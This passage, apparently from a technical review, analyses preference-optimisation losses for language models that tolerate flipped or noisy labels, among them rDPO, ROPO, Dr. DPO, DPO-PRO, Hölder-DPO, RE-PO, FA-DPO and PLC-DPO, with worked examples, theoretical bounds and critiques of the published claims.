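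For IPO the correction turns out to be an ordinary change of β. Writing h for the change in log odds, as before, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)(h − 1/(2β))² − ε(h + 1/(2β))²] / (1 − 2ε)

Multiplying out the squares gives h² − h/(β(1 − 2ε)) plus a constant, which is minimised at h = 1/(2β(1 − 2ε)). The corrected loss is therefore the IPO loss with β replaced by (1 − 2ε)β, the same adjustment that undoes the shrinkage of IPO's optimum. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the new β is 0.06. Corrected IPO keeps a finite target on every pair for any ε below one half.

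SLiC is less suited to the correction. Natarajan and colleagues show that the corrected loss stays convex in the margin for squared losses and the logistic loss that DPO uses, but generally not for hinge losses such as SLiC's. A convex loss has no poor local minima in which training could get stuck. rDPO stays convex because its simplified formula subtracts a straight line from the DPO loss, which does not change the curvature. A language model's loss is not convex in the parameters anyway, so convexity in the margin is less of an advantage here than for the linear classifiers in their paper.

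### Guarantees for simple policies

Unbiasedness alone does not show that the trained model writes good responses. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues partly address this with two theorems, which assume that the clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that labels flip at a uniform rate below one half, and that the user knows this rate. In their experiments, they tune ε instead of using a known rate.

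The clearest results are for log-linear policies, which give each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to e^(θ·φ(x, y)), where φ is a fixed list of d features and θ is a list of d weights that training adjusts. A language model fits this description if training changes only its last layer. The results also assume that the weights stay within a fixed distance B of zero, which stops the margins from growing without limit, but ordinary DPO training doesn't restrict the weights this way.

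Theorem 4.2 bounds the error in the learned weights θ̂. For log-linear policies and n preference pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between θ̂ and the best weights θ* is at most

[C / (γβ(1 − 2ε))] · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) + C′B√λ

C and C′ are constants. The distance mainly measures errors in directions where the responses of the training pairs differ, and λ ≥ 0 is a small number that adds some weight to the other directions. The factor γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the margins the policy can reach.

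The theorem also covers neural networks with bounded and smooth scores, but the bound then has an extra term that does not shrink as the dataset grows. The theorem therefore does not show that a neural network trained with rDPO approaches the best policy.

Theorem 4.4 converts the error in the weights into lost reward, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues state it for log-linear policies only. It needs an assumption called coverage: responses from the starting model must vary in every direction of the feature space. If the starting model never writes a polite refusal, for example, no preference data can show how good one would be. Under this assumption, the reward of the trained policy falls short of the best policy's by at most

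r_max · √(κ/2) · (the error in the weights)

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, and κ grows when the policies in the class vary in directions that the starting model covers poorly. The theorem requires λ to be at least of order √(d/n), which adds a term that shrinks only as n^(-1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. If the features of the training pairs cover every direction, λ can be zero, leaving only the term that shrinks faster, as 1/√n.

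In that case, the number of pairs needed to reach a given quality is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with DPO on clean labels, rDPO needs 1.6 times as many pairs at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. The gradient variance grows by the same factors, and Im and Li found the same factors for ranking accuracy with ordinary DPO. The need for more pairs thus comes from the label noise, and the correction does not remove that need.

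The ratios are more useful than the bound itself. If margins can reach 5, γ is about 0.007, and the required number of pairs includes a factor of 1/γ², or about 23,000. The theorem also compares rDPO only with the best possible policy, so it does not prove that rDPO beats DPO on the same noisy dataset.

### Privacy noise and deliberate corruption

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) extends the theory to data with two kinds of noise. One is random noise added deliberately to protect the annotators' privacy. The other comes from an adversary who inspects the dataset and sets the labels of up to a fraction α of the pairs.

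Randomised response, which Warner invented for surveys in 1965, protects annotators' privacy by reversing each label at random with probability 1/(e^b + 1) before the developer sees it, so nobody can be sure what a particular annotator chose. A smaller privacy budget b gives stronger protection because more labels flip, about 27% at b = 1 and 38% at b = 0.5. This is one setting in which the central assumption of rDPO holds, because the developer picks the flip rate and knows that it is uniform.

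Their loss is equivalent to rDPO when the only noise is random flips, but they derive it more simply. The label is 1 if it marks the first response as preferred and 0 otherwise. If the clean label is y and the noisy one is z, the average of z over flips is η + (1 − 2η)y. The corrected label (z − η)/(1 − 2η) therefore averages to y. At η = 0.2, a label of 1 becomes 1.33 and a label of 0 becomes −0.33. Because the DPO loss is linear in the label, using corrected labels makes it unbiased.

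The correction amplifies an adversary's changes to the labels if they come after the random flips of the privacy step. If the adversary acts before the flips, they apply to corrupted and honest labels alike, and the correction undoes their effect on average for both. At η = 0.2, changing a label from 0 to 1 after the flips moves its corrected value by 1.67, while the same change before the flips moves the average corrected value by only 1.

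Suppose that everyone prefers the same response, the privacy step flips 40% of labels, and the adversary sets 10% of them to the other response. If the corruption comes before the privacy step, 42% of the labels are wrong. Correcting for the 40% flip rate leaves an error equivalent to a 10% flip rate, which matches the share that the adversary changed. If the corruption comes after the privacy step, 46% of the labels are wrong, and the same correction leaves an error equivalent to a 30% flip rate.

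The bounds of Zhou and colleagues show the same difference. They again assume log-linear policies for DPO, or a linear reward model for RLHF. Apart from a term for λ, the error in the learned weights is at most of order

- √α/γ + (c/γ)√(d/n) if the corruption comes first
- c√α/γ + (c/γ)√(d/n) if the privacy noise comes first

where c = 1/(1 − 2η), with η now the flip rate of the privacy step alone. More data reduces the second term in each bound but leaves the first unchanged. Enough pairs can compensate for random flips, but no number of pairs compensates for an adversary who controls a fixed share of them. If the training pairs vary enough in every feature direction, α replaces √α, which is a better result for small α, and the extra factor c remains.

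For DPO, the loss in reward is proportional to these errors and also depends on how well the starting model covers every policy in the class. RLHF needs good coverage only of the policy it is compared with, provided it uses a cautious method that judges each policy by the least favourable reward consistent with the data.

With α = 0, Zhou and colleagues improve the guarantee for rDPO itself by showing that λ can be of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of √(d/n). This removes the slow n^(-1/4) term, so halving the error takes about four times as much data instead of up to 16 times.

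They also argue that the factor c is unavoidable under strong privacy, with b at most 1, because it matches a known lower limit on the error of any method. For the penalty when corruption comes last, they conjecture that the full factor c is necessary if the training pairs cover every direction, but that a better analysis could reduce it to √c otherwise. In a small test with GPT-2 Large, rDPO also did better when the corruption came first.

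The same two orders can occur in ordinary preference datasets. An annotator who misjudges a pair and then sometimes clicks the wrong button produces the milder order, as long as ε covers only the wrong clicks. Someone who tampers with a finished dataset produces the harsher order, and the tampering is more effective when ε is larger.

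## Losses that give less weight to suspect pairs

DPO, cDPO and rDPO all give a pair more weight the more strongly the model contradicts its label. Several other losses reduce the weight once the contradiction passes a certain point, so a label has less influence when it conflicts with a clear preference the model has learned in training. These losses don't need an assumed flip rate, although most have a setting that serves a similar purpose.

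### ROPO's gradient weight

Liang and colleagues designed the ROPO loss by choosing its gradient weight first. They took DPO's weight, σ(−m), and multiplied it by a factor that shrinks as the margin m falls:

weight = C · σ(−m) · (1 + α · σ(m)), where C = 4α/(1 + α)²

The user chooses α, which must be at least 1, and C scales the weight so that it never exceeds 1.

| Margin m | DPO | ROPO, α = 6 | ROPO, α = 14 | ROPO, α = 30 |
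|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With α = 14, the value in their main experiments, the weight peaks at a margin of −0.14, so the loss gives the most weight to pairs on which training has not yet moved the model either way. A pair at m = −4 gets about 31% of the weight of a pair at zero, whereas under DPO it gets almost twice the weight.

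As the margin becomes very negative, ROPO's weight levels off at C instead of falling to zero. C is 0.49, 0.25 and 0.12 for the three values of α. At α = 1, C is 1 and the weight keeps rising, as in DPO.

Integrating the weight gives the loss:

loss = C · [−log σ(m) + α · σ(−m)]

The first term is the DPO loss. Liang and colleagues keep it because it leads to softer preferences, which they think may protect minority views, and because its heavy weighting of contradicted labels may be useful when the data are clean. A smaller α worked better for dialogue and a larger one for summarisation. They attribute this to summary quality being more objective, which makes wrong labels matter more.

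### Why symmetric losses keep their minimum

The second term of ROPO, σ(−m), is an example of a symmetric loss. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose using such losses on their own, a method they call SymPO. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K at every margin. The reason uniform flips do not move its minimum takes three steps:

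1. Let m be the margin under the clean label. With a share η of labels flipped, the average loss is (1 − η)ℓ(m) + ηℓ(−m).
2. Replacing ℓ(−m) with K − ℓ(m) turns this into (1 − 2η)ℓ(m) + ηK.
3. For η below one half, this is the clean loss times a positive number, plus a constant. Whichever of two models has the lower loss on clean labels therefore also has the lower loss on noisy ones.

The argument applies to the average over a whole dataset, so it does not require a model that can fit each pair separately. DPO lacks this protection when a dataset compares several responses to the same prompt.

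A loss is symmetric exactly when its gradient weight is the same at m and −m. The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), has weight σ(m)σ(−m), which peaks at m = 0 and approaches zero as m moves away from zero in either direction. The ramp loss has a weight of ½ between margins of −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so a suspect pair with a margin below −1 has no effect. The unhinged loss, 1 − m, is also symmetric and noise-tolerant, but its weight is always 1, so it doesn't give suspect pairs less weight. It amounts to DPO without the gradient weight, which Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate.

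### What symmetric losses lose in calibration

A model trained with a symmetric loss does not learn how strong a preference is. Let q be the probability that a label marks the first response as preferred, and p the model's implicit probability for that preference. The average sigmoid loss is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This is linear in p, so it is smallest at p = 1 if q is above one half and at p = 0 if q is below. Training therefore pushes p towards 1 whether 51% or 99% of people prefer the first response.

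The noise-tolerance theorem of Liang and colleagues makes this point for the sigmoid term alone. The full ROPO loss also contains the DPO term, which flips do affect. Setting its average gradient to zero gives

p = q + α(2q − 1)p(1 − p)

The table gives the solution for α = 14.

| P | DPO, clean labels | DPO, η = 0.2 | ROPO, clean labels | ROPO, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
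| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Flipped labels barely change the probability ROPO learns for the clear preference, but they shift its probability for the close pair more than they shift DPO's. Even with clean labels, ROPO turns the close pair's 60:40 split into 88:12.

Nishimori and colleagues accept that symmetric losses recover only the ranking of the responses, but they prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained model to achieve higher true reward, on average, than the reference model. This is a weak guarantee. Ordinary DPO also meets it with unlimited data and a flexible model, because flipping labels at a uniform rate below one half preserves the ranking. Any practical advantage of symmetric losses must therefore come from models that cannot fit each pair separately or from finite training, though the guarantee does not fully extend to finite data.

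The paper also allows the flip rate to depend on which of the two responses is better. Suppose the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators label those pairs correctly but flip half of the other labels. The overall flip rate is 10%, and the paper treats the data as equivalent to data with uniform flips at that rate. This works if the order of the responses is unrelated to their content. If the first response always comes from GPT-4 and the second from GPT-3.5, all the flips favour GPT-4 and are no longer uniform. The paper's example of bias is an annotator who always picks the GPT-4 response. On pairs where the GPT-3.5 response is better, that annotator's flip rate is 100%, which is above the theorem's limit of 50%.

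### Training and dropping pairs in turn

ROPO does not rely on its loss alone. Liang and colleagues assign each pair a weight between 0 and 1, fix the sum of the weights, and minimise the weighted loss over both the weights and the model. For any given model, the best solution is a weight of 1 for the pairs with the lowest loss and 0 for the rest. Training therefore alternates between fitting and filtering:

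1. Train the model on the current pairs with the ROPO loss.
2. Compute the loss of every pair and drop the 20% with the highest loss.
3. For each dropped pair, sample several new responses from the model and match each with both original responses, always labelling the original as preferred. Add the new pair with the lowest loss to the data.
4. Repeat.

The first two steps never raise the weighted loss, and it cannot fall below zero, so it converges. Convergence does not guarantee that the remaining pairs are the correctly labelled ones. But the method reassigns the weights in each round, so a pair dropped by mistake can return if training on the others lowers its loss.

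The third step recovers prompts that the filter would otherwise lose. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to counter occupational discrimination, which the filter might drop because its label is wrong. But the new labels are themselves wrong whenever the model already writes a better response than the original.

ROPO's loss and DPO's loss both fall steadily as the margin rises, so sorting pairs by either loss gives the same order. ROPO can therefore find more flipped pairs only if training with it produces a model with better margins. Liang and colleagues prove that the sigmoid loss separates a flipped pair from a correctly labelled one if the model is within 50 percentage points of its optimum on both. In their DPO example, the limit is 4 points. Both conditions amount to the model favouring the correct response in both pairs, because the sigmoid loss has its optimum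 at 100%, which is 50 points from the untrained model's 50%, while DPO's optimum in that example is only 4 points from it. The better evidence for ROPO is therefore the TL;DR test, in which its loss picked out flipped pairs much more reliably than DPO's did.

Practitioners must also choose what share of pairs to drop. Liang and colleagues tried 10%, 20% and 30% and recommend 20%, because a larger share risks removing good data. They acknowledge that a fixed share may be too high or too low when the dataset's flip rate is unknown.

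### Dr. DPO and the "worst case"

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to do well on the least favourable dataset within some distance of the real one. The least favourable dataset gives extra weight to high-loss examples, which would make flipped labels more harmful. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, describe their loss, Dr. DPO, in these terms, but its formula does the reverse:

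loss = −β′ · log E[exp(log σ(m)/β′)]

Here E is the average over pairs, and β′ is a new setting, separate from β. In the gradient of this loss, each pair's usual DPO weight, σ(−m), is multiplied by σ(m)^(1/β′) and divided by the average of σ(m)^(1/β′) over all pairs. The total weight is therefore proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′) · σ(−m), which approaches zero when the model strongly disagrees with a pair's label.

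The reversal happens because Wu and colleagues look for the reweighted dataset with the highest expected log-likelihood, which is the most favourable one. In their toy example, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and the second has a flipped label. At β′ = 0.1, the first pair gets a weight of about 2 and the second a weight of about 0. A worst-case reweighting would put nearly all the weight on the flipped pair.

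As β′ grows, the extra weights become equal and Dr. DPO becomes DPO. A small β′ concentrates training on the pairs the model already fits. At the default β′ = 1, the weights in the toy example are 1.42 and 0.58. Wu and colleagues find that the best β′ falls as the noise rises, but they recommend the default as a starting point.

At its default setting of β′ = 1, Dr. DPO minimises −log E[σ(m)]. This is the same as maximising the average of σ(m), which is what the symmetric sigmoid loss does. If a training run computes the average within each batch, the two methods differ only in how much weight each batch gets. At this setting, Dr. DPO therefore has the same noise tolerance under uniform flips as the sigmoid loss, and the same tendency to turn slight preferences into near-certain ones.

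### Low-quality responses and a smaller β

Wu and colleagues distinguish flipped labels from low-quality responses, such as irrelevant or incoherent text. They argue that DPO can already cope with low-quality responses if β is small enough. Their reasoning treats the penalty for leaving the reference model as a limit on how far the new model may search for better responses. If R is the size of that search region, the matching β is

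β = √(V/(2R))

where V is the variance of the reward over the reference model's responses. A poor reference model calls for a wider search, so R should be larger and β smaller.

The formula shows that β falls as R grows, but that R should grow with the noise is only a plausible assumption. In their film-review experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced good training text with text from a model without fine-tuning, and β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1 when all of the text came from that model. On Anthropic-HH, the best β fell as they raised the share of rejected responses used to fine-tune the starting model.

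The Anthropic-HH experiment added noise only during supervised fine-tuning and left the preference pairs unchanged. The result supports using a small β when the starting model is weak, but provides little evidence about poor responses in the preference pairs. It also does not apply to flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped in the film-review data, lowering β did not bring performance back to that of a model trained on clean labels.

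### DPO-PRO and its uncertainty set

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do use a worst case in the usual sense. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate q of the probability that annotators prefer the first response, for example from several votes or from an AI judge's stated confidence. It then assumes that the true probability p could be any value that satisfies

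(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

The setting ρ controls the size of this range. For each pair, DPO-PRO trains on whichever value of p in the range gives the current model the highest loss. If the model favours the first response, this value is q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or 0 if that is negative. If the model favours the second response, it is q + √(ρq(1 − q)), capped at 1.

DPO-PRO thus gives more weight to whichever label conflicts with the model's ranking. Kim and colleagues show that the resulting loss equals the DPO loss plus a penalty on confidence. When the caps don't apply, the penalty is √(ρq(1 − q)) times the size of the margin, so for a given margin it is largest when annotators are evenly split. The table gives the best margin for ρ = 0.1.

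| q | DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.00 |

At this setting, DPO-PRO leaves the model at the reference on every pair where fewer than about 65% of annotators agree. It works like conservative DPO with a different smoothing rate for each pair. This makes sense when the split in q reflects real disagreement. If flips caused the split, they have already moved q towards 1/2, and DPO-PRO moves the learned probability further in that direction. For P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, q is 0.74 and the learned probability falls to 0.60.

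Kim and colleagues limit the worst case to the preference probability because a worst case over the whole dataset could put most of the weight on unlikely prompts. The restriction also reduces the computation needed. But the method has no effect on a pair with a single yes-or-no label, because q is then 0 or 1 and the range contains only q. For such data they suggest smoothing the labels first, which reintroduces a parameter much like ε.

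### Hölder-DPO and influence that falls to zero

In robust statistics, the influence of an observation is the rate at which the fitted model changes as observations like it enter the data. *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications* (2013) describes an estimator as redescending if the influence of extreme outliers tends to zero. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, apply this standard to preference data, where the outlier is a flipped pair whose margin goes to minus infinity. DPO's weight on such a pair goes to 1, so the pair's influence does not tend to zero.

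Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, replaces the KL divergence behind the DPO loss with the density power divergence, which is less sensitive to outliers. The loss they train with is the average over pairs of

−(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ)

where γ is a positive setting, 2 by default. Differentiating this gives a gradient weight of γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)², which goes to zero for strongly contradicted pairs.

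The choice of γ changes the method more than the paper suggests. At γ = 1, the loss is the squared error [1 − σ(m)]² minus 1. With unlimited data, it has the same minimum as DPO, so uniform flips shrink its probabilities just as much, even though it is redescending. At γ = 2, the gradient weight is the same at m and −m, so the loss is symmetric, which makes it noise-tolerant and also means it pushes every majority preference towards certainty.

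Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier DPO variant, including Dr. DPO, is redescending. That is hard to reconcile with Dr. DPO's formula, in which the weight of a single contradicted pair goes to zero as long as other pairs keep the average above zero.

### Estimating the share of bad labels

Hölder-DPO also estimates how many labels are wrong without a clean dataset for comparison. If flipped pairs have almost no influence, the model is in effect fitting only the correctly labelled share of the data, 1 − η. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's probabilities by a number ξ and work out which value fits best. That value should be close to 1 − η. Writing s for σ(m), their formula simplifies to

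estimated share of bad labels = 1 − mean(s) · mean(s^γ)/mean(s^(1+γ))

The paper's printed formula takes the minimum of this estimate and zero, but it should take the maximum. The method then marks the estimated share of pairs, those with the lowest s, as mislabelled.

The estimate is exact if the model assigns zero probability to every flipped label and equal probability to all correct labels. The table shows the formula's results at γ = 2 in less ideal cases.

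| Case | True share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels at s = 0.95, flipped at 0.05 | 20% | 19% |
| Correct labels at s = 0.6, flipped at 0.4 | 20% | 3% |
| Half the pairs at s = 0.9, half at 0.6, no flips | 0% | 7% |
| Every label memorised at s = 0.95 | 20% | 0% |

The formula measures how unevenly the model fits the labels. It fails to detect flips before the model has learned to give them low probability or after it has memorised them, and it treats real differences between clear and close pairs as errors. Fujisawa and colleagues rule out these problems by assuming that a well-trained model gives flipped labels negligible probability. This is reasonable when nearly everyone agrees, but when P = 0.6, a flipped label still has a clean probability of 0.4.

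In their film-review experiment, the estimates of the flip rate were accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. With 40% of labels flipped, the estimate was 24% at γ = 2, 41% at γ = 6 and 44% at γ = 8. At those three settings, 93%, 83% and 79% of the pairs marked as mislabelled really were. A user who doesn't know the flip rate cannot tell which γ gives the right estimate.

The method estimated that about 25% of the original Anthropic-HH labels were wrong. The researchers read some of the removed pairs and often found prompts that a model should refuse, where both responses supplied the information. In these pairs, the annotator had to choose between two bad responses, which is different from a flipped label.

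### Flipped pairs and hard pairs

A loss that depends only on the margin cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model has not yet learned. If the model favours the better reply by 2 in the mislabelled Anthropic-HH pair about dates, the margin under the label is −2. In a second pair, the label correctly ranks a short, accurate reply above a fluent one that contains an invented fact. But the model has learned to favour detailed replies and prefers the inaccurate reply by 3, so the margin is −3.

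For ROPO with α = 14, the flipped pair has a weight of 0.249 × 0.881 × 2.67 = 0.59, and the hard pair has a weight of 0.249 × 0.953 × 1.66 = 0.39. For Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, the weights before division by the average are 0.105 for the flipped pair and 0.045 for the hard pair. The table gives these weights relative to the weight of a pair with a margin of zero.

| Pair | Margin | DPO | ROPO | Dr. DPO | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
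|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | −2 | 1.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Hard, correct label | −3 | 1.91 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

All three robust losses reduce the weight of the correctly labelled pair more than that of the flipped pair. Hölder-DPO gives almost no weight to the pair the model could learn the most from.

How often a label that the model contradicts is correct depends on whether the model or the annotators make more mistakes. Suppose the model ranks 10% of pairs wrongly, independently of the annotators' errors. If 20% of labels are flipped, about 31% of the labels that the model contradicts are correct. If only 5% are flipped, about 68% are correct, and a loss that gives them less weight mostly weakens useful corrections. These losses therefore make more sense for very noisy data than for fairly clean data.

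Systematic errors make the problem worse. If annotators favour a feature such as length, the model may learn that preference early, and correct labels that oppose it then look suspect. This may be why Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in Cho and colleagues' test, where the flipped labels favoured shorter replies.

The papers that propose these losses partly acknowledge the objection. Liang and colleagues respond by keeping some of the DPO loss, limiting how many pairs they drop and generating new pairs for the prompts whose pairs were dropped. Wu and colleagues offer β′ as a setting for how much to trust contradicted pairs. Neither method distinguishes hard pairs from flipped ones. Nishimori and colleagues expect higher flip rates when the two responses are similar, but they leave flip rates that vary between pairs to future work.

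Fujisawa and colleagues are the most explicit about their method's assumption that the majority view is the truth and departures from it are noise. They consider this reasonable for instruction following but potentially harmful where minority opinions matter. They also found that training with DPO on data cleaned by Hölder-DPO worked better than training with Hölder-DPO on the original data. They conclude that simpler losses can work better once flipped labels are removed, and suggest using their method as a filter as well as a training loss.

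Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, object that these methods give a whole pair one weight, even though a wrong answer can contain many harmless words and a good one can contain an error. Their method weights individual tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It ranks the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in a batch, and treats a rejected token that ranks far above its preferred counterpart as a sign of noise. The method still relies on the model's own probabilities, so it can also mistake a correct token for noise if the model gives that token a low probability.

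## Estimating a flip probability for each pair

A single flip rate ε doesn't fit data in which annotators mislabel some kinds of pairs more often than others, so several methods estimate the probability that each label is wrong. Most base this estimate on the model being trained. If the model is wrong about a pair, these methods can give too little weight to the label that would correct it.

### RE-PO: the labeller's record

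*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether a label is correct from the probability the model assigns to it and how often the person who gave it is right. It uses expectation-maximisation, alternating between estimating which labels are correct and refitting the model to those estimates. Dawid and Skene applied the same method in 1979 to estimate the error rates of individual observers.

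Let a be a labeller's reliability, the share of their labels that are correct, so that 1 − a is their flip rate. Every a starts at 0.9. One round then has five steps:

1. Compute the margin m of each pair. σ(m) is the model's probability that the given label matches the clean preference.
2. Use Bayes' rule to get the posterior probability that the label is correct: w = aσ(m) / [aσ(m) + (1 − a)σ(−m)].
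3. Holding w fixed, train on −w log σ(m) − (1 − w) log σ(−m). This is the cDPO loss with ε = 1 − w for this pair.
4. Set each labeller's a to the average w of their labels.
5. Start again with the new model and the new reliabilities.

In practice, RE-PO does this batch by batch and moves each a only a tenth of the way to the new average.

If the model again favours the better reply by 2 in the mislabelled Anthropic-HH pair about dates, the margin m is −2 and σ(m) is 0.119. With a = 0.9, the posterior w is 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.088) = 0.55. The gradient weight is w − σ(m) = 0.43, about half of DPO's 0.88.

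Suppose the same labeller gave four other labels, with margins of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. Their posteriors are 0.94, 0.96, 0.99 and 0.99. The labeller's new reliability is the average of all five posteriors, 0.885. If the margins have not changed by the next round, the posterior of the suspect label falls to 0.51.

In RE-PO's formula, a posterior w near zero reverses the direction of training only if the labeller's reliability a is below one half, although Cao and colleagues describe the reversal without this condition. The log odds of w are m + log(a/(1 − a)), so if a is above one half, w exceeds σ(m) and the update still favours the given label. In one of their examples, a prompt asks for a single category number and nothing else. The preferred response gives the right number but continues with invented exercises, and the posterior for its label is 0.037. If the labeller's reliability is still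 about 0.9, the gradient weight is 0.03, so the label has almost no effect on the update.

The gradient equals that of the likelihood loss −log[aσ(m) + (1 − a)σ(−m)], which cDPO bounds from above. RE-PO therefore minimises that loss with flip rates learned from the data. Knowing who gave each label can make it possible to tell flipped labels from correct ones on hard pairs, which losses based only on the margin cannot do.

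| Pair | Margin | Reliability a | Posterior w | RE-PO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | −2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Hard, correct label | −3 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Flipped label | −2 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Hard, correct label | −3 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The flipped label gets more weight than the correct one if the labellers are equally reliable, but less if one is careless and the other careful. Many datasets, however, do not record who labelled each pair. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues assigned every label to one virtual labeller, so the posterior depended only on the margin.

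*RE-PO* extends its method to other losses by replacing m with the loss on the reversed label minus the loss on the given one. For DPO, this difference is m itself. For IPO, it is 2h/β, where h is the change in log odds, so the published formula turns IPO into the RE-PO version of DPO with 2/β in place of β. The result lacks IPO's finite target. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *RE-PO* claims exact equivalence only for losses that already represent a likelihood.

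### Can the data reveal a labeller's reliability?

Cao and colleagues prove that repeating step 4 converges to the true reliability if the model already gives the clean preference probabilities and these are not all one half. The average posterior equals the share of correct labels at the true value, and the likelihood has only one maximum.

The condition assumes away much of the problem, since one person's labels are not enough to separate P from the flip rate. Comparing them with a second person's labels shows who is more reliable, but not how reliable either of them is. Suppose that 74% of one person's labels and 66% of another's favour the first response on similar pairs. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 explain these figures if P = 0.9, but so do reliabilities of 1 and 0.83 if P = 0.74.

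The estimates for MultiPref fit this account. Most of its 227 annotators had estimates close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. When Cao and colleagues raised the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99, the main peak moved closer to 1 but the tail remained. The ranking of the annotators is therefore probably more reliable than their estimated error rates.

In a controlled test, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, added random flips and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B. The estimated reliabilities were close to the true ones, for one annotator and for two with different noise rates. However, the flips were random, which is the easiest case.

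### FA-DPO: flips that depend on the pair

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) model an error rate for each kind of pair instead of each annotator. They assume that an annotator first forms an honest preference and that distraction or tampering then flips the label with probability ε, which varies between pairs. Their method, FA-DPO, trains on the same likelihood loss as RE-PO, with 1 − ε in place of a. For a pair with a margin of −2, the weight is 0.43 at ε = 0.1, zero at ε = 0.5 and −0.09 at ε = 0.8. FA-DPO can therefore reverse labels on a kind of pair that annotators usually get wrong, even if the same annotators are reliable on other pairs.

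A logistic regression estimates each pair's flip probability, ε, from six features. These are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log probabilities under the model, and implicit rewards. Xu and colleagues expect long or unusual text to tire annotators and lead to more mistakes. Training alternates between updating the regression and the language model.

Because most pairs have only one label, nobody can measure the flip rate of a single pair. The regression solves this by pooling pairs with similar features. If the clean probability on such pairs is 0.9 but only 74% of the labels agree with it, ε must be (0.9 − 0.74)/0.8 = 0.2. Three conditions make such estimates possible:

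- The model must already give accurate clean probabilities. Otherwise, P = 0.74 with no flips explains the same labels.
- The features must vary independently. If longer pairs always had larger length differences, the regression could not tell which feature caused the flips.
- Some clean probabilities must differ clearly from one half. At P = 0.6, raising ε from 0 to 0.45 lowers the share of agreeing labels only from 60% to 51%. Close pairs therefore reveal little about their own flip rate, although they may have the most flips.

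The theorem of Xu and colleagues states that gradient descent quickly finds the right regression if the first two conditions hold and the features and parameters are bounded. The regression step is not convex in general, contrary to their description, because when P is strictly between 0 and 1, their loss levels off at a finite value as the predicted log odds of a flip grow. The theorem is therefore better evidence for convergence from a good starting point than from an arbitrary one.

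None of the six features depends on which response the label favours, so both possible labels on a pair get the same ε. This stops the regression from treating a label as flipped simply because the model disagrees with it. But FA-DPO also cannot represent a preference for length. In the earlier example of annotators who favour longer replies, it can estimate only the overall flip rate of 20% if the length features look the same whether the longer reply is better or worse.

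The FA-DPO simulations avoided this problem. Xu and colleagues generated flips with a logistic model on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and reversed every label whose predicted flip probability was at least 0.8. To make the task harder, they gave FA-DPO only the length features. Its estimates still had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual flip probabilities. They also had a correlation of 0.95 with average length, so length alone was probably enough to identify most of the simulated flips.

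### PLC-DPO: pairs with no clear winner

A low posterior in RE-PO suggests that the opposite label is right, but some pairs have no right label, such as the two replies about San Diego or two equally bad responses. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, therefore distinguish three cases: a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. Each training step works as follows:

1. Subtract the running average of recent margins from m and divide by their standard deviation, which gives a standardised margin z.
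2. Give the three cases scores of z/0.55 for a correct label, −z/0.55 for a flip and −|z|/1.15 for a tie, each plus a constant. Exponentiate the scores and scale them to add up to 1.
3. Use these weights to average three losses: the DPO loss, the DPO loss on the reversed label, and log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest at a margin of zero.
4. Mix the result with ordinary DPO. The corrected loss has a share of up to 85% when one case dominates and no share when all three are equally likely.

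Suppose, with the numbers of the default recipe, that the three constants are equal, the average margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. For the pair with a margin of −2, z is −1.5 and the weights are 0.98 for a flip, 0.02 for a tie and less than 0.01 for a correct label. After mixing, the gradient weight is 0.07, compared with 0.88 under DPO. PLC-DPO therefore removes nearly all of the push towards the wrong response. It does not reverse the push, because the reversed loss is already small when the model ranks the pair in the reversed order.

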